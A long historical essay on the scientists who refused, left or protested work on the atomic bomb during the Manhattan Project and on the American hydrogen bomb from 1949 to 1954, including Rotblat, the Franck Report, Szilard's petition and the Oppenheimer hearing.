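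Rotblat had the idea of a bomb in Warsaw in February 1939 and spent months trying not to pursue it. In a passage The Independent quotes, he compared himself to someone "trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease". That August he showed his calculations to his professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who could find nothing wrong with them. Wertenstein would not tell him what to do, but said he would not work on a bomb himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat proposed starting work on the bomb to James Chadwick, the physicist he worked under in Liverpool. By then, as he recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989), he had worked out a rationale of deterrence, which was that if Hitler got the bomb, only the threat of retaliation with another would stop him from using it.

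### Those who declined

Lise Meitner, who had explained the physics of fission with her nephew, Frisch, refused to join the British physicists going to America. "I will have nothing to do with a bomb," she said. *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* (Watkins, 2011) describes several cases, including hers. Max Born, a German refugee in Edinburgh, thought only force could bring Hitler down but detested the idea of doing it by killing women and children in their homes. Franco Rasetti, who had belonged to Enrico Fermi's research group in Rome, took a post at Laval University in Quebec and told his former colleagues that he objected to using nuclear research for war. Leon Katz, a Canadian, spent part of the war making the US Navy's large guns more accurate but turned down an offer to work on the bomb.

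The American physicist Isidor Rabi declined to become Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos, partly because he did not want three centuries of physics to culminate in a weapon of mass destruction. He stayed in radar research, which he thought more likely to win the war. But he advised Los Alamos as a consultant and watched the first test.

Watkins thinks the refusers turned out to be right, because Germany never built a bomb and the Americans used theirs on Japan. That judgement relies on facts nobody had in 1941. If the German project had been as advanced as the refugees feared, we might remember Born and Meitner as people who left others to deal with Hitler. A better defence is that Born and Katz objected to a particular way of fighting, and that objection did not depend on Germany's progress.

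Watkins also says, correctly, that nobody could have built the bomb if every scientist had refused, but a handful of people could not make everyone refuse. Fermi built the first reactor without Rasetti, and Frisch went to Los Alamos without his aunt, Lise Meitner. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the refusals delayed the project.

### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and began measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission. He was living with the Chadwicks that March when General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, came to dinner. In his 1985 essay, Rotblat writes that Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were then dying every day on the Eastern Front, and the remark struck Rotblat as the betrayal of an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr would also come to Rotblat's room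 at eight in the morning to listen to the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to discuss the arms race Bohr expected between East and West.

The size of the project gave him another reason for doubt. If the Americans needed so much money and labour, and still had not finished, the Germans were unlikely to be first. He kept working because he could not rule out a German short cut. Late in 1944 Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans had abandoned their project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

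Chadwick disagreed with him and warned him to expect unpleasantness from the Americans. The head of security at Los Alamos, Captain Peer de Silva, then showed Chadwick a thick dossier that made Rotblat out to be a spy. He was supposedly planning to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, drop in by parachute and hand over the secrets of the bomb. The dossier had one true element, which was that Rotblat had been visiting a woman in Santa Fe. He had Chadwick's permission, but the visits broke a security rule. The agents had made up conversations and put dates to them, and he could show that he had been somewhere else on those dates. (They had not noticed Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two Los Alamos physicists who really did give secrets to the Soviet Union.)

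De Silva admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, whose contributor exchanged emails with Rotblat shortly before his death, officials threatened to arrest him if he did. Colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left in Poland. That was true. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* reports that in March 1945 he learned the Nazis had murdered her at Belzec. His colleagues gave him a farewell party. On his way home, the box holding all his notes and letters vanished from the train between Washington and New York.

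### How well the story stands up

Rotblat had not wanted to talk about this story, and he told it in print only after forty years, when an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him for it. His later tellings differ in places. In the essay, Groves calls subduing the Soviets "the real purpose" of the bomb, but in the 1989 interview he calls it "one purpose", which is much less shocking. Rotblat told the *New York Review* that the remark was not what finally made him go, and he left it out of the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*. The only other guest he mentions hearing it is Chadwick, who did not reply. The story is still quite believable, because Groves testified in 1954 that he had come to regard Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge, and that he had run the project on that basis.

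The news about Germany is in every version, so it is probably the real reason. The historian Martin Sherwin, who conducted the 1989 interview, questioned when Rotblat had heard it. Rotblat was sure that Chadwick had told him in October 1944. Sherwin knew of no firm evidence until late that year, when the Alsos mission, an American intelligence team that followed the Allied armies through Europe, examined German papers in Strasbourg. Rotblat may have been a month or two out, or Chadwick may have had an earlier report. Chadwick had already shared secret intelligence with Rotblat when he asked him to work out whether the Germans could poison London with radioactive shells, which Rotblat concluded they could not. Either way, Rotblat had the news before he sailed on Christmas Eve.

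Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds, though writers often describe him as the only one who did. His official reason for leaving was family worry, and if he had died before 1985, that is probably all historians would have found. Another scientist who left on moral grounds might have agreed to a similar story and never corrected it. We can be more confident that there were no such cases among the senior physicists, whose lives biographers have examined closely, than among the junior staff.

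### Why the others stayed

Rotblat asked other scientists, both before his departure and long afterwards, why they had not left too. Most often they told him they were curious whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test in the New Mexico desert. Some were willing to put it off until peace came, because they believed the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save many American lives. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these scientists were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide.

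That last judgement is harsh, and he had little evidence for it, since he was in England from the end of 1944. But other scientists admitted to curiosity. Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wrote in July 1945 that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. According to CERN Courier, Richard Feynman said ruefully near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

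In asking his question, Rotblat also assumed that his colleagues knew what he knew. He had learned about Germany from Chadwick, who heard such news early. Sherwin told him that the news reached Los Alamos much later, and that the physicist Philip Morrison was calculating German capabilities until quite late in the war. Scientists in Chicago wrote that they had lived "in constant apprehension" of a German bomb until the last day of the European war. For these scientists, the original reason for the work lasted until May 1945. By then the first test was ten weeks away, and the United States was still fighting Japan, whose troops had shown that they would inflict heavy casualties even with no hope of winning.

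A scientist could reasonably have stayed to shorten that war. He might also have thought he would have more influence over the bomb's use from inside the project than from a hospital physics department. Several hundred people in Chicago were in a position to find out whether insiders had that influence.

### The Franck Report and the panel's answer

The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had built the first reactor and worked out how to make plutonium. By 1945 its scientists had solved their main problems and had time to discuss what would happen after the war. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on the bomb, recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, against a military target with other buildings around it. Arthur Compton, the project's leader in Chicago, told his staff. Ten days later seven of them, led by the refugee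 physicist James Franck, had written a reply.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) makes a case that is more political than moral. It argues that the basic science was common knowledge and that Russian physicists could repeat the American work within a few years. The United States could not monopolise the world's uranium, and a larger stockpile would not protect it, because nuclear weapons favour whoever attacks first. Only an international agreement could make the country safe, but other nations would hardly trust an American proposal to ban the bomb if America had built it in secret and then used it without warning. The report therefore recommends that the government first show the weapon to representatives of the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island". If Japan then rejected an ultimatum, and the United Nations and the American public approved, the United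 States could still use the bomb.

They argued separately, to readers who thought such an agreement was hopeless, that an arms race was coming anyway and the first explosion would start it. America should therefore delay even a demonstration until it had a bigger lead. This advice would have spared Japanese cities, although that was not its purpose.

The army disliked the Franck Report enough to censor the secret copies in ink. A censor changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand" and blacked out one sentence. The report's forecast was good. It predicted that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

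Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton had added a note saying that the report left out the lives the bomb would probably save. He also thought that if nobody used the bomb in that war, the world would have no adequate warning about the next one. Historians do not know whether Stimson ever read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists.

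The question did reach the Interim Committee's scientific panel (Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence). In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) answered that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also took Oppenheimer's view that scientists had no special competence in politics or war. He later said, "We didn't know beans about the military situation."

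Morton (1990) gives the practical objections in *The Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*, a history published by the US Army. A dud after a public warning would have been a disaster. If the Americans named a place in Japan, the Japanese might move prisoners of war there. Only two bombs would be ready by August, and Groves thought it would take two to end the war. These are serious objections, although the fear of a dud weakened after the New Mexico test succeeded on 16 July. No Japanese observers were invited to that test, which was itself a large explosion in a desert.

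The panel could not propose a demonstration partly because nobody had tried to design one. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, points out that the project put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier and no technical effort into using them to end the war without bloodshed. The scientists could have helped design a demonstration without claiming any political expertise. A detailed plan, with detonation heights, yields and the odds of failure, would at least have given Stimson a specific proposal to consider, even if he rejected it.

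The panel also advised telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office of scientific and technical information, the Interim Committee decided on 21 June that President Truman should mention a new kind of weapon to the Russians at the coming Potsdam conference.

### Szilard's petition

In the spring, Szilard had taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, but Byrnes refused to show it to Truman. Then the authorities suddenly banned telephone calls to Los Alamos from Chicago and from Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, and Szilard guessed that a test was close. In a recollection reproduced by Indiana University, he says he knew by then that he could not stop the government from bombing Japanese cities, but he wanted scientists to go on record against it.

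The first version, dated 3 July, is the stronger one. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945) called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it. *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), which went with the copies for other sites, accepted that the chance of influencing events might be small. But Szilard wrote that Americans were blaming ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their lives by speaking, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of some of their superiors.

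He softened the text to win more support. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, Szilard (1945) conceded that the country might in some circumstances have to use the bomb. He asked Truman not to use it unless the surrender terms had been published in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Seventy people signed this version, including Szilard, and about a dozen of them worked in biology or health. Of the seven scientists who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed the petition.

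At Oak Ridge a version of the petition spread quickly until the military stopped it, on the grounds that it implied that a usable bomb existed. The final Chicago petition went from Szilard through Compton and Colonel Kenneth Nichols to Groves, who kept it until August. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) gives this route and concludes that neither Stimson nor Truman received the petition. Morton's version, in which 64 scientists sent a petition directly to the President, makes the protest sound more effective than it was.

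Getting the petition to Truman faster might not have helped much. On 23 July Harrison (1945), in *Department of the Army Files*, telegraphed Stimson that the attack might be possible from 1 August and almost certainly would be before 10 August. On 26 July the Allies published the Potsdam Declaration, which set out terms of surrender, and the Japanese government publicly dismissed it. Truman could have read Szilard's final petition and believed that he had done what it asked. Szilard could have replied that the declaration was not detailed enough, since it did not mention the bomb or what would happen to the emperor. But to get eleven more signatures, he had replaced the flat objection of 3 July with a condition that the government could claim to have met.

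Szilard was right that the signers risked neither life nor liberty, but signing still had consequences for them. On 4 July, while the petition was circulating, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser looking for evidence against Szilard. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two later government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many of them left the project. He infers, reasonably, that officials used the lists to retaliate. Few of the signers kept working on weapons after the war. Some could not get security clearance, and others did not want to continue.

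### Teller's reasons for not signing

Szilard hoped that Teller would collect signatures at Los Alamos. Teller (1945) replied in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* that he had decided to do nothing. He had "no hope of clearing" his conscience, because the work was so terrible that no protest would save the scientists' souls. He did not think that any agreement could outlaw a single weapon, and he saw getting rid of war as the only hope. For this, people had to know the facts, and "actual combat use might even be the best thing" to convince them. He added that the accident of having made the bomb did not entitle scientists to a voice in how it was used.

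The argument about publicity is better than it may look, and Compton made much the same one in his note on the Franck Report. But it makes the people of the target city a means of teaching everyone else. Teller also wanted the public to take responsibility for the bomb, but using it before telling them about it left them out of the most important decision that summer.

In one published copy of the letter, Teller says he "should quit working" if Szilard convinced him on the moral question. Wellerstein's transcription has "keep working" instead. "Quit" fits better with the sentences before it, in which Teller says that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work. He was probably telling Szilard that he could imagine leaving but not protesting.

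Later in life Teller said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of helping, and that he was ashamed of it. There is some support for this, because he sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter with a note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views. But Teller argues the case with conviction in the letter, and nothing in it suggests that he had given in to his boss. He also claimed at times to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote five weeks earlier.

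### The Chicago poll

Between the two versions of the petition, Compton had Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, poll the Chicago scientists. Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups individually. Each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he polled. He left out the nearby Argonne laboratory and the patent division.

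| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender", at the least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", then offer another chance to surrender before "full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Hold "an experimental demonstration in this country, with representatives of Japan present", then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
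| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons", but demonstrate publicly how effective they are | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the weapons in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have read these figures in opposite ways. JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's blog, gives both of the usual totals, 87 per cent in favour of some military use (options 1 to 3) and 72 per cent in favour of a demonstration first (options 2 and 3). The second total is misleading because it combines two very different kinds of demonstration. Option 3 means an explosion on American soil with Japanese observers. Option 2 means a *military* demonstration *in Japan*, and the contrast with the "experimental" demonstrations in options 3 and 4 suggests an attack on a real target. Morton reads it as an attack on "a military objective".

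If that is right, 92 of the 150 voters, or 61 per cent, were willing to see an atomic bomb used on Japan without a harmless demonstration first. The other 58 were not, but only 19 of them ruled out military use altogether. We cannot know what each voter for option 2 had in mind, and some may have pictured a naval base with few people near it. But an official could have described Hiroshima as option 2, because one bomb fell on a city that contained military targets and Japan then had a chance to surrender, although the United States bombed Nagasaki only three days later. When Washington asked Compton for his view on 23 July, he said he voted with the majority. He thought the bomb should be used, but no more drastically than was needed to make Japan surrender.

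The published transcript's date for the vote, "Thursday afternoon, July 18", must be wrong, because 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. The heading of the *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945), "Thursday, 19 July 1945", confirms this. The bookseller's account places the poll before the New Mexico test of 16 July, and the Thursday before the test was 12 July. The most likely explanation is that someone misread a 2 as an 8. The date matters a little because on 12 July the voters did not yet know that the bomb worked.

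### Whether leaving together could have changed more

None of this seems to have altered when, where or how the United States used the bomb. The planning was too far along. By the end of 1944, when Rotblat sailed, the air force had a list of possible Japanese targets and was training a squadron to deliver the weapon. In April 1945 Groves told Truman's advisers that the target "was always expected to be Japan" (quoted from declassified files in Burr, 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). Historians disagree about whether Truman made a real choice or simply let the plans go ahead. If he did choose, it mattered more that Groves held the petition back. But even Ralph Bard, who sat on the Interim Committee, did not change the outcome when he dissented from bombing without warning.

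The protests had more effect after the war. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* recounts that members of the Franck group helped start the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and that local groups merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of nuclear energy.

The effect of a mass departure would have depended on the date. Around the end of 1944, Los Alamos was working on two designs. The uranium bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and the designers were confident enough to use it without a test. The plutonium bomb needed explosives to squeeze a metal core evenly from all sides, and *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* reported difficulties with it that "we have not as yet been able to solve". Very few people anywhere understood that problem. If a few dozen of them had left with Rotblat,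 the plutonium bomb would probably have been months late, but the uranium bomb might well have been ready on time.

The United States would then have had the Hiroshima bomb in August but not the Nagasaki one. Groves did not expect a second uranium bomb until towards the end of the year. Japan might have surrendered anyway, since the Soviet Union declared war on it two days after Hiroshima, or it might have fought on until the American invasion planned for November. A delay could have saved the people of Nagasaki, but it could also have led to more deaths elsewhere, and nobody can say with much confidence which is more likely.

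Secrecy made it almost impossible for the staff to leave together in 1944. Most of them did not know that the German project had failed, and the one man who left for that reason could not tell them. Some of the technical staff also could not resign because they were enlisted soldiers.

By May 1945 everyone knew that Germany had lost, but much less work remained for a protest to delay. The scientists with the time and inclination to object were mostly in Chicago, where the essential work was already done, and Los Alamos could have finished the bombs without them. A walkout at Los Alamos might have delayed the project by some weeks, and Truman would have had to ask why his bomb designers had stopped work.

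There is little sign that enough of them wanted to. Oppenheimer opposed even a petition. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, thought the petition was a good idea but believed the military had made its decision long before. In Chicago, where opposition was strongest, only 19 of 150 voters wanted to rule out military use of the bomb. Many scientists left Los Alamos in 1946, when the war was over and they had universities to go back to.

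## The American hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1954: refusals and a disputed delay

The physicists who went back to their universities in 1946 left a second weapon unfinished, the hydrogen bomb, which Teller had suggested in 1942. Its designers called it the Super. It uses an atomic bomb to fuse heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel is cheap and a designer can keep adding more, so the bomb's power has no built-in limit. In June 1945 Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, the panel that could think of no useful demonstration of the atomic bomb, recommended developing the Super. By late September, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they advised against it. Compton wrote that they would rather lose a war than win one through the human disaster the weapon would cause.

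Within about three years, the Cold War had led Fermi and Compton to support the hydrogen bomb again. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, trace these reversals through the archives and find that Teller was the most consistent participant. Most of the others changed their minds at least twice. For some months in 1949 and 1950, though, many of the country's best physicists were reluctant at the same time and wrote down their reasons. A government board later ruled on whether they had slowed the work.

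### The advice of October 1949

In September 1949 an American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Within weeks Teller, Lawrence and Lewis Strauss were pressing for a crash programme to build the Super. Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over the bomb programme from the army. The Commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October.

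Oppenheimer wrote on 21 October that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. Nine days later he signed a statement that nobody should ever produce it. He and several others attributed much of this to James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, who had said that the bomb would be built "over my dead body".

No member of the General Advisory Committee (1949) would endorse a high-priority programme for the hydrogen bomb, even though they gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing one within five years. In the same report they asked for more fissionable material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general.

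Conant, Oppenheimer and four others signed the majority statement. They wrote that using the Super would mean deciding "to slaughter a vast number of civilians", and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They wanted the United States to renounce it whatever the Russians did, and so set an example of limits on total war. They argued that if the Russians built a Super and used it, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals.

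Fermi and Rabi signed a separate statement in even stronger moral language. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and said that no ethical principle which gives dignity to an individual, including an enemy civilian, could justify its use. More cautiously, they proposed that the President declare it wrong to start such a programme and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. If the Soviet Union refused, the United States could reconsider.

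Oppenheimer later described the committee's position more mildly, but under cross-examination in 1954 he conceded that the majority had opposed the programme itself and not just a crash effort. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* reprinted the exchange.

Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told President Truman that he saw no moral line between one big explosion and many smaller ones that did as much damage. He asked what distinguished the thousand square miles that one Super might scorch from the thousand that 143 atomic bombs could destroy. This was a fair question for people who had just asked for more atomic bombs. Lee DuBridge, who had signed the majority statement, gave the best answer. Without claiming that atomic bombs were moral, he asked why the country should make its moral position worse if it was already bad.

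The committee's other reply, that the Super was too large to aim at anything except a city, has held up less well. Its members knew that smaller hydrogen bombs might be possible but saw no chance that they could compete with atomic bombs on cost. The nuclear powers later built thousands of hydrogen weapons much smaller than the one the committee had in mind.

### Truman's decision

The five atomic energy commissioners split three to two against the weapon. Truman then asked three officials to advise him, and Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, had the deciding vote. Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer and was baffled. He asked a colleague how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example".

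On 31 January 1950 the three officials unanimously recommended going ahead, one of them reluctantly, and Truman approved in a seven-minute meeting. He announced that day that he had told the Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a poll that week, 73 per cent favoured building it and 18 per cent opposed it. In March, partly because Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying, Truman secretly ordered preparations for production, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work.

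Galison and Bernstein think the January decision was virtually inevitable, given Truman's own inclinations, his trust in Acheson and the pressure from Congress and the military. The advisers had delayed it by three months at most. Truman had also forbidden government scientists to discuss the question in public, so they could not find out whether voters would have listened. Voters might have, since about half the people in the same poll wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first, and by March that had risen to 68 per cent.

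### Bethe changes his mind

Teller most wanted to recruit Hans Bethe, who had led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos during the war. When Teller visited him in October 1949, Bethe thought seriously about returning full time, but then he talked it over with two other émigré physicists, Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. The conversation left all three agitated. Bethe and Weisskopf agreed that after a war with hydrogen bombs, even one that America won, the world would no longer be the one they wanted to preserve.

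In February 1950 Bethe told Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor as director of Los Alamos, that developing the hydrogen bomb was morally wrong and bad for national security. He said he would stay out of all discussions of it, although he might change his mind if there was a war. That month he and eleven other physicists called on the United States to promise never to use the bomb first.

In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, Bethe (1950) argued on moral grounds that Americans had little quarrel with the Soviet Union's professed aim of a decent living for everyone. They objected to its methods, such as labour camps and informers, and he said they would betray their own cause if they fought those methods with mass slaughter. But he accepted one reason for building the bomb, to deter the Russians from using theirs. He therefore objected more to using the weapon, or treating it as just another bomb, than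 to owning it under all circumstances, which makes what he did next less of a reversal than it looks.

The Korean War began in June 1950, and that summer Bethe started working on the hydrogen bomb. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe said he did so mainly in the hope of proving that it could not be made. Such a proof would have applied to the Russians as well, and he thought it would have made the United States safer than the weapon could.

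This plan had two problems. Showing that one design fails does not show that every design fails, and the Advisory Committee had warned that it might take many tests to rule the weapon out. Finding the faults in a bad design can also help somebody think of a good one. Something like this happened after new calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's design was close to hopeless. Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with a different approach that worked. Bethe (1982) believed that despair over the old design drove Teller to invent the new one. He wrote this in 1954 in *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay the government kept secret for decades.

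After that Bethe worked on the bomb in earnest, and he was at Los Alamos in early 1952 while the theorists were solving serious problems with the design. He thought that once a country was in a race, it clearly had to try to win. But in the 1954 essay he still called the development of the hydrogen bomb a calamity and thought that the government should have tried to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

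Bethe's conduct is easier to defend if the Soviet Union was going to build the weapon anyway, because his help may then have prevented a Soviet monopoly. That defence is weaker if the American programme drove the Soviet one, and Bethe himself had argued in 1950 that Truman's announcement may have caused the Russians to make the same decision.

### Fermi, Ulam, von Neumann and Wheeler

Fermi's position after January 1950 was ambiguous. By Teller's account he refused to join the project, yet he worked at Los Alamos in the summers and did not withdraw much from the research. In the summer of 1950 he and Ulam calculated that the fusion reaction in Teller's design would probably die out. Fermi may have welcomed that result, but it was also very useful to the programme, because it stopped the laboratory from spending more years on a bomb that would not explode.

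Ulam, who had returned to Los Alamos in 1946, later wrote that he never had moral doubts about the work. He did not think it immoral "to try to calculate physical phenomena", and he saw the question of whether the bomb was worth having as grave but separate. He accepted that scientists should not start projects that might end horribly, but once the possibility existed, he thought it better to find out whether it was real, and safer to leave that to scientists than to demagogues. He also thought it conceited to suppose that a weapon could not be built without one's help.

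That last point is true for most people, but Ulam was a poor example of it. He checked Teller's design on his own initiative, without waiting for fast computers, and he and an assistant, Cornelius Everett, found the first serious errors. A few months later he supplied part of the idea that replaced it. Few people in the programme would have been harder to replace. His distinction between calculating and deciding is also the one Kutz rejected in the case of Miriam, who only works in the lab. Ulam did his calculations at a weapons laboratory, where they were meant to help build a bomb.

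John von Neumann, a mathematician and designer of early computers, wanted the hydrogen bomb built. "I don't think any weapon can be too large," he said, according to Oppenheimer. He remained confident in 1950 when the calculations went badly, and he helped with the computing that the later designs needed.

The physicist John Wheeler was more typical of those who joined. He was on sabbatical in Europe when the Commission asked for his help, and he did not want to go. In Copenhagen, Bohr asked him whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb. Wheeler left for Los Alamos. Bohr took the danger of nuclear weapons seriously and had been warning of an arms race since 1944. But his question to Wheeler was about the atomic bomb, which America already had, and it did not show that Europe needed a bigger one.

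### Two verdicts on the delay

Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953. That December the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and the following spring a three-man board held hearings on his loyalty and whether he was a security risk. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the main charges. Teller testified that if Oppenheimer had given the project his moral support in 1945, many scientists would have stayed at Los Alamos and the country would have had the bomb about four years sooner.

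Two of the three board members decided against Oppenheimer. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes their finding that opposition to the bomb by many people, of whom he was the most influential, "did delay the initiation of concerted effort". They thought recruiting had been harder because scientists knew of his views and he had never said publicly that he had changed his mind, but they did not accuse him of sabotage. The third member, Ward Evans, found nothing in the testimony to show that he had hindered the bomb.

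Bethe testified that there had been no delay. When Truman gave the order in January 1950, there was no clear technical programme, and the more the theorists calculated, the less promising the existing plan looked. Until early 1951 the project lacked the idea it needed, and in Bethe's view extra people could not have made any more progress without it.

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. The board was talking about when a concerted effort began, and Bethe about when it could have succeeded, so opposition may have delayed the start of that effort without delaying the bomb.

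The board had good evidence that recruiting was hard. In March 1950 Bradbury complained of an "absence of enthusiasm" among Oppenheimer, Bethe, Weisskopf and the people they influenced. Julian Schwinger, a theorist at Harvard, would not come as things stood, and Richard Feynman was fairly definitely not coming either. A year later Wheeler asked Feynman again, telling him there was at least a 40 per cent chance of war by September, but Feynman still declined. His reasons may not have been moral, since he was about to spend a year in Brazil. Wheeler eventually set up a group at Princeton, because "the men won't come to the work".

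It is less clear how much of this was Oppenheimer's doing. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name* reports Bradbury's testimony that Oppenheimer neither hindered the programme nor recruited for it. He advised Wheeler about the Princeton group. When Teller presented the new design in June 1951, Oppenheimer supported it warmly, as Teller acknowledged. Oppenheimer later called the design "technically sweet" and said that when scientists see something like that, they go ahead with it and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

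The Theoretical Division still grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950. For most of that year they were working on a design that could not succeed, or preparing a test that they expected to go well but that would not solve the design's main problem. If Feynman and Schwinger had joined them, they might have found the errors a few months earlier, and might also have had the new idea.

Bethe had reasons to deny a delay. He was a friend of Oppenheimer, he had opposed the weapon himself, and he wrote his 1954 essay to rebut a book that accused Los Alamos of stalling. But he pointed out that, besides the missing design idea, a hydrogen bomb needed a much better understanding of atomic bombs, which the laboratory did not have until 1950 or 1951, and fast computers, which became available in 1951 and 1952. Even if somebody had thought of the new design earlier, turning it into a bomb would have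 taken longer than it did.

Teller maintained that the new design followed naturally from earlier work, so more effort would have produced it sooner. Galison and Bernstein find it odd that Teller's critics called his idea a stroke of genius to show that nobody had delayed it, while Teller had to play down his own achievement to complain of a delay. Soviet physicists developed their own true hydrogen bomb and tested it in November 1955, which suggests that the idea did not depend on one man. But they had an advantage, because the Americans had already shown that such a weapon was possible.

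If Bethe was right about genius, Teller's refusal would have mattered most. In 1952 Bethe wrote that the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly every scientist to give up, and that only Teller's persistence had kept the search going. Yet within a few months of his discovery, Teller was no longer essential. In the autumn of 1951 he quarrelled with Bradbury over the timetable and the choice of staff, and left. The laboratory still tested the first full-scale device on schedule, on 1 November 1952, less than twenty months after Teller and Ulam had written up their first proposal. How easily a scientist can be replaced can change within a year, as a programme moves from needing an invention to needing a team to build it.

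The reluctance of 1949 and 1950 therefore probably delayed the bomb by some months at most, and perhaps not at all. Teller's estimate of a four-year delay is very hard to believe, because it implies that the bomb could have been ready in 1948, before the computers and improved atomic bombs it depended on.

The board's finding about recruitment raises a moral question even if the delay was small, because it in effect blamed Oppenheimer for not being enthusiastic. When the case reached the Atomic Energy Commission in June 1954, commissioner Thomas Murray voted to end Oppenheimer's clearance because of his associations with communists and his lack of candour with security officers. But in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Murray (1954) rejected the criticism about enthusiasm. He wrote that a government may command a citizen's service but not his enthusiasm.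 A scientist with moral doubts has a right to voice them, and sincere moral opposition need not make anyone a security risk. An adviser still may not block settled government policy, but Murray did not find that Oppenheimer had done so.

Most of the Commission agreed that Oppenheimer should lose his clearance, and he never got it back. The Secretary of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. Other opponents of the hydrogen bomb had suffered less. Conant failed to become president of the National Academy of Sciences in 1950, and the chemist Wendell Latimer, who favoured the bomb, later told the FBI that he had helped to defeat Conant.

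### The exodus of 1946

Far more scientists left Los Alamos in 1946 than ever refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. Bethe's figures show that the Theoretical Division, which had the main responsibility for designing weapons on paper, lost many of its scientists.

| Date | Scientists in the division | State of the hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime | Over 30 | A small group under Teller studies it |
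| 1946 | 8 | A conference judges that it will probably work |
| Start of 1950 | 22 | Truman orders the programme to continue |
| End of 1950 | 35 | Teller's original design looks hopeless |
| 1954 | Over 50 | The United States tests a bomb that an aircraft can carry |

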